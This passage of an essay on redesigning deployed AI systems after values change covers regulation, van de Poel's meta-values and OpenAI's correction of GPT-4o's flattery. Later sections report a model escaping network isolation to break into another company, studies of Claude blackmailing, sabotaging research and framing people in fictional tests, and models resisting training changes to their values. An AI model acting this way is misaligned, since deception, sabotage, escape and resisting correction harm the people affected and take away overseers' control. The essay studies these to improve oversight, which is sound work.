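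American rules for medical AI are narrower. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if they recurred. The FDA can also order manufacturers of certain devices to study them after release. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged manufacturers of AI devices to plan how to monitor the devices' performance in use.

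These American rules concern safety and performance. A diagnostic program that became less accurate for one ethnic group could fall under them, because a missed diagnosis can injure a patient. But suppose doctors came to rely on the program so heavily that they stopped asking patients what they wanted. This would undermine patients' autonomy even if the program met every accuracy requirement, and nobody would have to report it unless a patient was physically harmed.

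### Noticing a value that nobody listed

Operators need other methods to discover values that their indicators do not cover. Umbrello and van de Poel observe that any fixed list of values may omit some that matter in a particular situation. Asking stakeholders helps, but they may fail to put an important value into words, and the designers may not know who all the stakeholders are.

They recommend testing a system in a series of trials, starting very small and gradually including more people, because some effects appear only when people use it in their daily lives. Some concerns can surface even earlier. Before the Netherlands had a contact-tracing app, sixty scientists and other experts warned the government that such an app might give people a false sense of security, so that they took fewer precautions and infected more people. Critics of the German health-data app feared that employers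 might require it, although the government had promised that using it would be voluntary. Such a requirement would have increased the number of users, so an operator that measured success by that number would have counted it as an improvement.

After release, complaints are often the earliest sign of a new concern, but an operator can easily overlook them. Suppose an assistant with a million users harms one in a thousand of them in a way that nobody anticipated, and one in fifty of those complains. If the operator receives 5,000 complaints in the same period and uses software to sort them into existing categories, the software may put the 20 complaints about the new harm under "other" or spread them across several categories. The operator could regularly have people read the complaints that fit no category, along with a random sample of the rest.

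People cannot report a harm they do not know about, as with the secret risk scores in the Dutch childcare-benefit case. Telling people that a system has made a decision about them, and giving them a simple way to object, therefore also improves monitoring. Incident reports from staff can fill some of the gaps if the form lets them describe what happened in their own words. If the only options are "injury", "data breach" and "discrimination", staff will report few other kinds of harm.

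Public texts may show a change in values before complaints do. De Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin (2022), in *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies*, look for such changes with topic models, which are statistical methods for finding groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. A topic model can detect concern for a value in articles that never name it. For instance, articles about smart electricity meters might increasingly mention burglars, daily routines and strangers knowing when a family is at home, without using the word "privacy". Researchers can run the model on scientific articles, newspapers or policy documents from successive years to see when the group of words becomes more common. Tzeng and Dignum describe a related approach by Liscio and colleagues, which identifies the values that matter in a particular context from texts about it.

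The method is better for tracing broad changes over years than for detecting early problems with a single product. It also reflects the concerns of people who publish, which may differ from those of welfare applicants or hospital patients. A surge of articles may follow one scandal and soon subside. Even a lasting increase shows only that people are discussing a value more, not that they have good reason to give it more weight.

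If millions of people write with the same few AI assistants, a concern that appears more often in public texts may come partly from the assistants. A company that used those texts to update its assistant's values could mistake the assistant's influence for independent public opinion, much as the transplant centre could with Maria's judgements. The company could reduce this risk by also interviewing people directly, including some who rarely use AI.

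## How a deployed system can be redesigned

An operator who finds that a system harms a value can retrain the model or change who uses the system, for what purpose and under which rules. Changing how the system is used is often easier than retraining, and sometimes better.

### Use, design and intended values

Van de Poel describes three feedback loops that can start when a system's realized values differ from the intended ones. The people responsible can change how the system is used, change its design, or revise the intended values.

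The imaginary tax office could need any of the three. Suppose its officials treat a flag as proof of fraud and freeze people's refunds. The detector is only meant to pick out returns for a closer look, so the office can retrain its officials without changing the detector. But if the detector flags too many honest members of a minority, even well-trained officials will investigate the wrong people, and engineers have to change the detector. Now suppose the investigations are accurate but take eight months, and families who depend on their refunds fall behind on rent. Nobody at the office had thought of protecting people from hardship. Once the office adopts that value, it can design for it, for instance by paying small refunds before an investigation ends.

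Designers of ride-sharing apps such as Uber revised the values they designed for after the apps were in use. TU Delft reports that it became clear only after people had started using these apps that they contributed to violence against women, including rape and murder. It took some time before designers made women's safety a value to design for, with better driver screening, an emergency button and a way for passengers to share their ride with trusted contacts.

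Two checks usually show which change a harm calls for:

| Did the designers intend the value? | Does the system serve it when people use it properly? | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | How people use the system |
| Yes | No | The design |
| No | Yes | The intended values, then how people use the system |
| No | No | The intended values, then the design |

The check on proper use has to be made on the current system, because a self-learning system that passed at release may fail later. This check is also the easier one to abuse. Blaming users is the most convenient diagnosis for a company, and a general-purpose chatbot has no clear standard of proper use against which to test it. If many people misuse a product in the same way, the designers should treat the misuse as a result of their design, as chain saw makers did when they added a second switch.

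Van de Poel argues that redesigning a few components of a system can be enough, and that institutions are often good candidates because rules determine how people work with the technology and react to its results. The tax office could keep its detector as it is and use it to offer people help with their returns instead of investigating them. At a 7% error rate, 6,650 honest people a year would get an unnecessary letter, which is a much smaller harm than an unnecessary investigation. However, the office would catch less fraud and would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

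### The life-cycle method

Umbrello and van de Poel propose a design process in which redesign is a normal step. It has four phases, which designers repeat as often as necessary:

1. In context analysis, they study the setting in which people will use the system. The German health-data app, for example, appeared during a pandemic, when governments wanted to protect public health but also to let people travel and work again.
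2. In value identification, they draw on three sources. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals supply values that the system should promote, such as good health. An expert group of the European Union supplies values that any AI system should respect: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Stakeholders supply values that matter in the particular setting.
3. In formulating requirements, they treat the two main kinds of value differently. Values to promote become criteria that the design should meet as far as possible, while values to respect become limits that it may not cross.
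4. In prototyping, they test the design on a small scale and then on a larger one. Umbrello and van de Poel extend this phase to the system's whole life, so designers go on treating a released product as something they are still testing.

Suppose bus companies began requiring passengers to use a contact-tracing app. Some passengers might then switch off their phones to hide whom they had met, a risk Umbrello and van de Poel mention. A technical test would miss this because the app would still work on every phone that was switched on. Designers who noticed the problem would have to return to the first phase, since using the app would no longer be voluntary. They might add voluntariness to the list of values and require that the app never display anything a bus driver could ask to see.

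The German app went straight into use because the crisis was urgent. Umbrello and van de Poel understand why this was tempting but suspect it was unwise.

The method covers what to do in each round, but not when a new round should start, who should pay for it or who can order it. On when to start, Umbrello and van de Poel say only that there is reason to redesign a system when it fails to achieve its intended values or has side effects that bring in new ones. Nearly every system has some undesirable effect, so an operator needs a more specific criterion for starting a new round.

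An office could use a cost comparison as the trigger for a redesign. Suppose an unnecessary investigation costs an honest person the equivalent of €150, and correcting the detector costs €200,000. A fault that causes 1,900 extra investigations a year does €285,000 of damage, so the correction pays for itself in less than nine months. But a fault that causes 100 a year, all in one small group, does €15,000 of damage, and the correction takes more than 13 years to pay for itself. An office that used this trigger would never fix the second fault.

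The method's distinction between criteria and limits suggests a better rule. When a system crosses a limit, such as a maximum gap between groups, the operator should act whatever the drawbacks. When it does less well on a criterion it should promote, such as catching fraud, the operator can weigh the benefits of a redesign against its drawbacks, which should include the risk of making something else worse, as retraining for a new task often did in the experiments of Elcock and colleagues.

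Redesign is hard to fund because organizations often pay for a system as a project that ends at launch. An organization that has spent its whole budget by then will be slow to find faults it cannot afford to correct. It could set aside part of the budget for redesign, as building owners do for repairs.

Authority is harder to arrange, because the people who notice a problem often lack the power to fix it. An official may see that the detector is unfair but be unable to switch it off, and an office that leases the detector may have no right to retrain it. It helps to separate the power to stop a system from the power to change its values. Someone on duty should be able to stop it within an hour, but revising its values should take a slower procedure. Who should authorize the revision depends on who could lose from it.

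### Designing for later changes

Redesign is easier if the original designers prepared for it. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend adaptability, flexibility in use and value robustness as strategies for coping with value change.

A technology is adaptable if people can change its composition or configuration. For example, a chatbot is more adaptable if its rules on political content are in a separate document that the operator can edit without retraining the model. But adaptability also makes harmful changes easier. Grok, for instance, began to post extremist statements after an update to its instructions.

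A technology is flexible in use if people can use it in different ways without changing the product. Van der Weij and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that people can turn down by hand if they come to care more about saving energy. A transplant centre could get similar flexibility from a program that shows doctors each patient's expected years of life, risk of rejection and waiting time separately instead of combining them into one ranking. If the doctors came to give waiting time more weight, nobody would have to change the program. But two doctors might also weigh the same facts differently on the same day, which would make decisions about patients less consistent.

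A technology is value-robust if it remains good enough when people rank, understand or specify the relevant values differently. Designers have to write down several sets of values that people might come to hold, and compare how each possible design would do. Suppose the tax office scores two detectors out of ten:

| Design | If catching fraud matters most (as now) | If equal treatment matters most | If privacy matters most | Average |
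|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uses many personal details | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.0 |
| Uses few personal details | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 |

Van der Weij and colleagues suggest choosing the design with the best average score, which here is the one that uses many details. But that design would be unacceptable if people came to care most about privacy. An office that wants a robust detector should instead set a minimum score for every case, such as five points, and choose among the designs that reach it. This would lower present performance by two points, and it would protect the office only against the changes it had thought of, since nobody can score a design on a value that has yet to emerge.

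Value robustness can conflict with technical robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change, because designers often make a product technically robust by making it harder to adjust. For example, a chatbot trained to resist every attempt to talk it out of its rules will also resist a user who has a good reason for an exception.

### Mechanisms for moral change

All three strategies leave it to people to notice that values have changed. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise*, argues that systems acting on their own in moral matters would also need a mechanism for moral change. In her view, most researchers trying to give AI systems values recognize only two tasks: identifying the right values and incorporating them into the system. Delacroix thinks ethics is always a work in progress, with no final answer to how people should live, so even a system that had today's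 values exactly right would need some way to revise them.

A system that keeps inferring values from people's behaviour seems to have a way of being redesigned after deployment, because its values change when theirs do. Delacroix objects that such a system would strengthen the status quo. Moral change may begin with a few people who break a rule on principle, and a system that learns from what most people do is unlikely to recognize why those few matter.

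Learning systems can also become too certain. Suppose a system has recorded 1,000 decisions in which people put privacy first 20% of the time, and they do so in 80% of the next 100. The average over all 1,100 is still only about 25%. Delacroix cites research on ways to keep such systems responsive to unexpected data. A simple way would be to count only the latest 200 decisions, which would give 50%, but then a passing mood would affect the estimate as much as a lasting change.

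The alternative is to let the system work out better values for itself. Delacroix fears that it would move so far ahead that people could no longer discuss its reasons with it. She also expects that people who leave moral questions to machines will lose the ability to ask them, much as unused muscles waste away. Part of her argument rests on the debatable claim that computers cannot have habits, and so cannot be surprised in the way that makes people reconsider their lives. But her worry about people losing their moral judgement through disuse does not depend on that claim.

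Delacroix therefore prefers systems that support human decisions and regularly disturb people's routines. The transplant program might ask Maria for her own choice before showing its recommendation, and occasionally present a case in which thoughtful people reject the usual answer. This would take up a busy doctor's time, but the centre would gain a record of judgements uninfluenced by the program's advice on the same case.

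### How OpenAI corrected GPT-4o

OpenAI's correction of GPT-4o in 2025 shows a full cycle of release, failure and redesign, and the company has published an unusually detailed account of it. According to OpenAI, it checked each update to the model in several ways. It ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff talked with the model to see how it felt to use. OpenAI also ran safety tests, mainly for direct harm that a malicious user could cause. Finally, it gave the new version to a small number of users and studied their ratings and how they used it.

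These checks were badly suited to catching flattery. Some tests imagined a malicious user, but a flattering model mostly harms people who mean no harm themselves. The user trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not yet include any of this work. Some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the good figures.

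The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched their reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took longer because it had to keep the service stable. It was useful to have both measures, because the prompt change limited the harm while the full fix was under way. Restoring the previous version also removed the update's improvements, such as fresher data.

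OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then changed its procedures as well as its model. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations. The promise to block releases over such problems is probably the most important change, because OpenAI had overruled a warning in April.

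OpenAI then turned to retraining. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to change but affect answers less than further training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons at length 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% rarer with the standard GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% rarer among paying users.

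The trials with real users are better evidence than the test, because a model trained to score well on avoiding flattery may do well on a similar test and still flatter people in ways the scoring misses. The percentages are relative, so they do not show how common flattery remained. Still, a fall of about 70% in ordinary conversations is a large change, and it was not limited to a few test questions.

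OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, so its changes up to this point had repaired a design that failed to serve an intended value. Its later work on emotional reliance comes closer to revising the intended values. The company admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus and said it would now treat it as part of its safety work. It consulted more than 170 mental health experts for an update in October 2025, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations fell by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance, so it can check later versions for a problem that the old release process did not cover.

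OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it after some paying subscribers said they needed more time and preferred its warmth. Their feedback influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot should be. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Even among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, that share would be half a million people.

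These complaints are hard to classify. Some users may miss the model's warmth, which can be good for people, and a company that removed it along with the flattery would have overcorrected. Others may miss the model because it agreed with them, which would be a want and not a value. Letting users adjust the warmth respects both groups, as long as the warmest setting does not bring back the flattery.

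### Whether retraining changes values

OpenAI's figures show that retraining a model can change how it behaves in conversations like those in the new training data. It is harder to establish that the model will act on the same value in a new kind of situation.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, examined this with older versions of Anthropic's Claude, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. They placed the model in fictional scenarios in which it worked as an agent with a strong goal and could advance that goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Before retraining, it did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then retrained it on different kinds of example:

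| Training examples | Amount of text (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 29 | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 | about 1% |
| Good advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 | about 1% |

Showing the model the right action thousands of times had surprisingly little effect. Adding the reasons for the action worked much better, even with the same kind of scenarios. The most efficient training material was conversations in which a user was tempted to break a rule and the assistant only had to help the user think it through, although these were the least like the test. Claude had rewritten each of the assistant's answers to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers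 left out that step.

The model that had learned from advice also did better in a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test result but not the separate audits. Such training is risky because the developer loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains. For example, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios.

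Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the original problem arose from a gap in training. Almost all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, so when the model had to act alone in a dramatic plot, it relied on what it had learned from earlier texts, including science fiction, about how AIs behave. As evidence, they report that it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

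These improvements survived later reinforcement learning, but that training itself aimed at harmlessness, so they might not survive months of practice at programming or sales. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thought and what they themselves thought, which suggests that they had not fully adopted what they learned. This difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Lindsey (2026), writing at the same company seven months later, is more sceptical. *Interpretability team priorities update* states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' account, because their first attempt also generalized poorly and they had to try many variations to find examples that worked better. A developer should therefore expect a first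 attempt at retraining to fix less than it seems to.

Lindsey also explains that it is getting harder to learn why a model did something. Developers often read a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team therefore also studies the activity inside the model. Knowing the cause matters for redesign because a model that blackmails someone because it misread its instructions needs a different remedy from one that understood them and disregarded them.

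Retraining is beginning to require less human work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models by itself to correct ten categories of failure, including violations of privacy. It found a method that improved benchmark scores in every category without making the models less capable. Anthropic cautions that benchmarks only approximate real-world behaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive training on other tasks. If automated retraining becomes routine, developers will have an even greater need for tests that nobody has used for training.

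None of these experiments replaced one value with another. Anthropic's standards ruled out blackmail both before and after the retraining, so the researchers were correcting a model that fell short of them. A developer that changed its standards would have to teach a model to give up a view that its earlier training and millions of older texts supported. Explaining the reasons may help there too, but the experiments do not show that it would.

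### Changes approved in advance

Redesigning a regulated product raises the legal question of whether it must be checked again, because the regulator or the provider has checked only the original version. Repeating every check after every update would make a self-learning system impractical, but skipping them all would defeat the purpose of the first approval. European and American law both address this by letting companies describe some changes in advance.

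Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must show through a conformity assessment that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. For instance, a company whose software ranks job applications could document that it will retrain the software every month and keep the gap in wrong rejections between men and women below two percentage points. For most such systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the quality of the plan depends heavily on the provider's honesty. Like the duty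 to monitor, these rules will have little practical effect before December 2027.

In 2022, the US Congress explicitly authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices. Guidance that the agency finalized in December 2024 recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The changes should generally keep the device within its original intended use.

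Such plans work well against drift. Suppose a program that detects skin cancer becomes less accurate because clinics have bought new cameras. The manufacturer could have foreseen new cameras, and it knows that a corrected program should find as many cancers as before, on every skin tone. It can therefore write down the retraining method, the test and the pass mark years ahead.

When values change, a redesign no longer has an agreed standard to meet. If patients came to expect an explanation of the program's result, a plan about cameras and accuracy would not help, because nobody would have decided what counts as a good explanation or how to test for one. The manufacturer could still add explanations, but it would first have to establish whether they required a new application.

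Providers can plan for some value changes in advance. A provider that expects stricter views on fairness could obtain approval for any permitted gap between zero and two percentage points, then tighten the requirement later without a new assessment. That would cover a change in how people specify a value. A wider plan might also cover some changes in priority, but it could not cover a value that nobody has thought of yet.

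Planned changes can also contain value judgements that look technical. If a plan let the manufacturer of the cancer program adjust the balance between missed cancers and false alarms, the manufacturer could decide alone how many healthy people should have a biopsy to save one life. A regulator should therefore approve narrow limits for such adjustments or ask for a new application.

Requiring fresh approval for a real revision of values is reasonable because it gives outsiders a chance to object. But the cost of approval also gives companies a reason to leave an outdated design alone. The AI Act strengthens this incentive for older products. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply. A company with an old program for ranking job applications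 may therefore avoid the Act's requirements as long as it does not improve the program much.

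## What must stay fixed so that the rest can change

Every kind of redesign depends on people still being able to change the system, and a self-learning system could take away that ability as it adapts. For example, OpenClaw lets an agent rewrite the file that contains its standing instructions. If one instruction is to save a copy of the file before every change, the agent might delete that line while shortening the file, and its operator could no longer undo later changes.

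### The argument for meta-values

Van de Poel argues that designers should use hard constraints to stop a self-learning system from changing the few features that let people correct it. Because of ignorance and indeterminacy, designers cannot foresee everything the system may become, so they cannot prevent every bad development. People must therefore be able to see how the system has changed, understand why, and change it back or into something better. The features that make this possible are part of the system too, so adaptation could remove them. The imaginary tax office can repair a detector that has become unfair, but not if the detector has also become impossible to change.

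Van de Poel calls the values behind these constraints meta-values. They limit how a system may evolve, whereas what he calls object-level values, such as fairness, apply to what it does. His candidates for meta-values are reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability, though he says there may be others. His conclusion lists monitorability instead of transparency.

Discussions of AI ethics often apply the same words to single decisions. The tax office could apply them in both ways:

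| Value | Applied to one decision | Applied to the detector's evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | An official can cancel an investigation | Engineers can restore last month's detector |
| Adaptability | An official can handle an unusual case differently | Engineers can make the detector serve a value it never served before |
| Transparency | A taxpayer can learn why the detector flagged her return | The office can find out which update increased the number of flags, and why |
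| Accountability | A named official answers for the investigation | A named manager answers for letting the update stand |

Being able to explain how a system evolved does not guarantee being able to explain its decisions. The office might know exactly which update caused a problem and still be unable to tell a taxpayer why the detector flagged her. For systems that make important decisions, van de Poel therefore wants explanations of both.

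He suggests that a system regularly store versions of itself so that its evolution can be reversed. Stored versions also help to find the update that caused a fault. Suppose the office has 33 of them, and the oldest is fair but the newest is not. If the fault has persisted since it arose, testing the middle version shows which half of the series it arose in, and four more tests identify the update responsible. The office can run every test on returns it has already investigated, without burdening anyone else. But each version has to include the system's memory, instructions and tools as well as its weights. Restoring SE-Agent's weights, for example, would not have restored its refusals, because its own notes had weakened them.

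#### Why harm and fairness are not on the list

Van de Poel thinks people are highly unlikely ever to want harmful or unfair AI systems, but he still leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm at the object level. What counts as harmful or fair depends more on context, and is more open to change, than what counts as reversible. If Amsterdam had permanently built its standard of fairness into its welfare model, it could not have adopted the competing standard later, even for good reasons.

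Meta-values keep correction possible, but the reason to correct something has to come from other values, such as fairness. A system can therefore satisfy every meta-value and still treat people badly. For example, officials used the Dutch childcare-benefit model for years, though they could presumably have switched it off at any time.

They are also little help when a single action does irreversible damage. Designers may therefore have good reason to fix a few narrow prohibitions at the object level too. A ban on helping to make nerve gas is much less likely to become outdated than a general instruction to be fair.

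### Meaningful human control

The meta-values are meant to keep a system's evolution under "meaningful human control". The term comes from debates about military drones, in which many people thought it wrong for a drone to decide by itself to kill someone and wanted a human to decide, with adequate information and time to reflect. Van de Poel notes that soldiers in ordinary wars often lack both, so he treats the standard as an ideal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the concept to the design of robots and AI systems in general, and van de Poel applies it to how such systems change.

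People can have control in his sense without approving every update. ByteDance's recommender updates itself every few minutes, and someone who had to approve each update would soon do so without thinking. Control would be more meaningful if people let the updates run, watched their effects and kept the power to undo them. This works only if people can notice and correct a fault before it does serious damage, so a system that can do great damage quickly needs tighter limits on how it may change.

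### Release as a social experiment

If control comes partly after release, the release is partly a test. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is experimental in some respects, because people have run reactors for decades but have hardly begun to store waste that must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years.

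Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but do not know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology may be so entrenched that changing it is very hard. Value-sensitive design tries to escape the dilemma by anticipating effects early. Van de Poel recommends introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and improving it along the way. Schiaffonati similarly distinguishes control based on anticipation from control that people exercise once a product is in society, according to *Editors’ Overview*, the introduction to a collection of articles on such experiments.

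Medical researchers normally ask people for informed consent before experimenting on them, but van de Poel doubts this would work for new technology. It is hard to identify everyone affected, and requiring each person's consent would let anyone block a technology that benefited everyone else. The information people would need to make an informed choice may also not exist yet. He therefore starts from the broader principles of medical ethics, which are to avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just.

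*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues, 2023) lists the sixteen conditions that he derives from these principles and from a fifth, responsibility. The people running the experiment should monitor it, be able and willing to stop or adapt it, and expand it deliberately. They should also avoid making the technology too entrenched to remove. Democratically legitimate bodies should approve the experiment, and the people it affects should be able to influence it and withdraw. Harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

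Real systems meet these conditions to different degrees. Taxpayers cannot withdraw from the tax office's experiment, so it matters more that an elected parliament approves it and that people are compensated for mistakes. Chatbot users can usually leave, but no elected body approved the chatbot's release.

A company might also use the word "experiment" as an excuse, by treating the people it harms as useful data. The conditions are meant to prevent this. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, notes that the word implies that people can stop or adjust the technology if its results are unacceptable. By that standard, a company that could not withdraw its product would not be running an experiment. The study adds that experiments should teach people about values as well as risks, for instance how the balance between two values shifts once a technology is in use.

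### Leaving people room to intervene

Because Van de Poel prefers experiments, he wants to preserve human indeterminacy, people's room to intervene in a system. A chain saw needs little of it, but a self-learning system's algorithm can develop in an unexpected direction (technical indeterminacy), so people need room to respond.

He also has a democratic reason for giving users some room to adapt the system. They may rank values differently from the designers, and future users may rank them differently again.

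One objection is that people can misuse this room, as when an update brought Grok's discarded instructions back into use. Van de Poel replies that designers should decide case by case how much room to leave, and that some misuse may be worth accepting. This is reasonable, but it does not specify how much room is too much.

Who may intervene can depend on how much damage the intervention could do. Stopping the tax detector delays some investigations, so anyone on duty could have permission to do it. Restoring a tested version is riskier because a manager who disliked a correction could use it to bring back the biased detector. Two people acting together might have permission to do it, as long as the system recorded their action. Giving the detector a new aim could do the most damage, so it should require the slowest procedure. This arrangement leaves people plenty of room to intervene without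 letting any one person make every kind of change alone.

### Whether meta-values may change

Van de Poel describes meta-values as immutable, which fits poorly with his other work. A year after calling explainability a partly new value, he said that a system's evolution should never remove values like it. His framework for experiments also draws on Dewey, who regarded moral principles as hypotheses to test in new situations. If other principles are hypotheses, it is unclear why reversibility should be an exception.

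Reversibility can also conflict with other values. Suppose a court orders the tax office to erase the records of people it wrongly listed as fraudsters. Older versions of the detector learned from those records, so the office may have to delete those versions too and lose some of its ability to go back. A rule against ever deleting a stored version would prevent the office from respecting a right to be forgotten.

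The objection is much weaker if "immutable" means only that the system cannot change its meta-values by adapting. People could still revise them through a demanding procedure, much as many countries require more than a simple majority to amend their constitutions. If people could not revise them, the meta-values could become another form of value lock-in. The procedure should be most demanding for revisions that would make later revisions harder. For example, if the office shortens how long it keeps old versions from five years to one, it can lengthen the period again, but it cannot recover the versions it has deleted.

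### Where to put the fixed parts

A rule-based program can contain a line of code that its other parts cannot alter, but a language model's weights have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to accept correction, but further training may weaken that disposition, as self-training weakened the refusals of the agents that Shao and colleagues tested. In experiments, some models have even acted to preserve their current values when they expected training to change them.

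The parts that must stay fixed should therefore be outside the model. An operator can store versions of the model on a disk that the system has no permission to write to, and run the off switch on separate machines. Laws and contracts can stop the operator from removing these protections when they become inconvenient.

OpenAI has adopted a similar arrangement for its most advanced models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that in July 2026 an OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company now handles a model from training to release. The model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Each review covers the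 safeguards as well as the model.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment (training the model to behave as intended) is reliable enough on its own. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function, and retraining a model cannot remove it. If the system breaks down, the models' output stops too. This arrangement comes close to van de Poel's hard constraint.

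The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. On September 20, a model in training found a gap in the network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. If most of that time was spent deciding what to do, a faster switch would have helped little. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

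Both incidents also show that a capable model may find a way around a barrier even when the barrier is outside the model. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break through the barriers so that it can find the gaps first.

The comparison has limits because Control Room covers research, where a sudden halt delays OpenAI's work. A hospital that depended on an AI system might harm patients by stopping it within 35 seconds, so it would need staff or a simpler program ready to take over. Stopping a system also does not correct whatever was wrong with it.

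OpenAI could also remove these protections, since it built them. An internal advisory group may examine its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but outsiders have no vote. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for requiring structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI aspires to make these full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. Outsiders could check such documents, and a legal requirement would be harder for a company to drop than a promise.

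### What restoring an old version cannot undo

Restoring an old version of a system does not undo its effects on the people who have used it. If the transplant centre restored its program to the January version, Maria would keep the views she had formed since. Van de Poel accepts this limit. He asks only that the system's own evolution be reversible, and considers it unrealistic to ask the same of every consequence.

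Skills are a serious example, because workers who leave decisions to AI may lose the skill and knowledge to make them, as Hosseini and colleagues warn. Suppose that each year a tenth of the tax officials who can select returns without the detector leave, and nobody trains their replacements to do it. After seven years, fewer than half would remain. The office could still switch the detector off, but it would no longer have enough people to select returns without it, so it might keep using a detector it knew to be unfair.

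Withdrawing a version of an AI system can also be harmful in itself when people depend on it. It can affect individual users, such as the ChatGPT subscribers who missed GPT-4o, and organizations that have built products and routines around the current version. Restoring an earlier version could break those products and routines.

Van de Poel's conditions for experiments partly fill this gap, since they cover compensation for irreversible harm and the need to avoid entrenchment. To meet them, the tax office could have its officials select a tenth of all returns without the detector. That would take staff time every year, which the office would have to justify even while the detector was working well. An operator should therefore test both whether engineers can restore an old version of the system and whether people can manage without it.

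### Systems that guard their own values

Machine ethicists such as Wallach and Allen would instead have AI systems keep themselves within moral bounds. Stored versions help only after something has gone wrong, but a system that recognized a harmful action could refrain from it immediately, even when no human was watching.

Van de Poel first objects that machines are still far from having moral intelligence, and he bases this partly on the fact that nobody fully understands what human moral abilities consist of. He argues that if AI could not be responsible without such intelligence, there would be good reason for a moratorium on AI. His other objection, that the added complexity would cause more surprises, applies even to a morally capable system. For example, a tax detector that protected its own idea of fairness might block an update meant to correct that idea.

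#### Moral competence in the models of 2026

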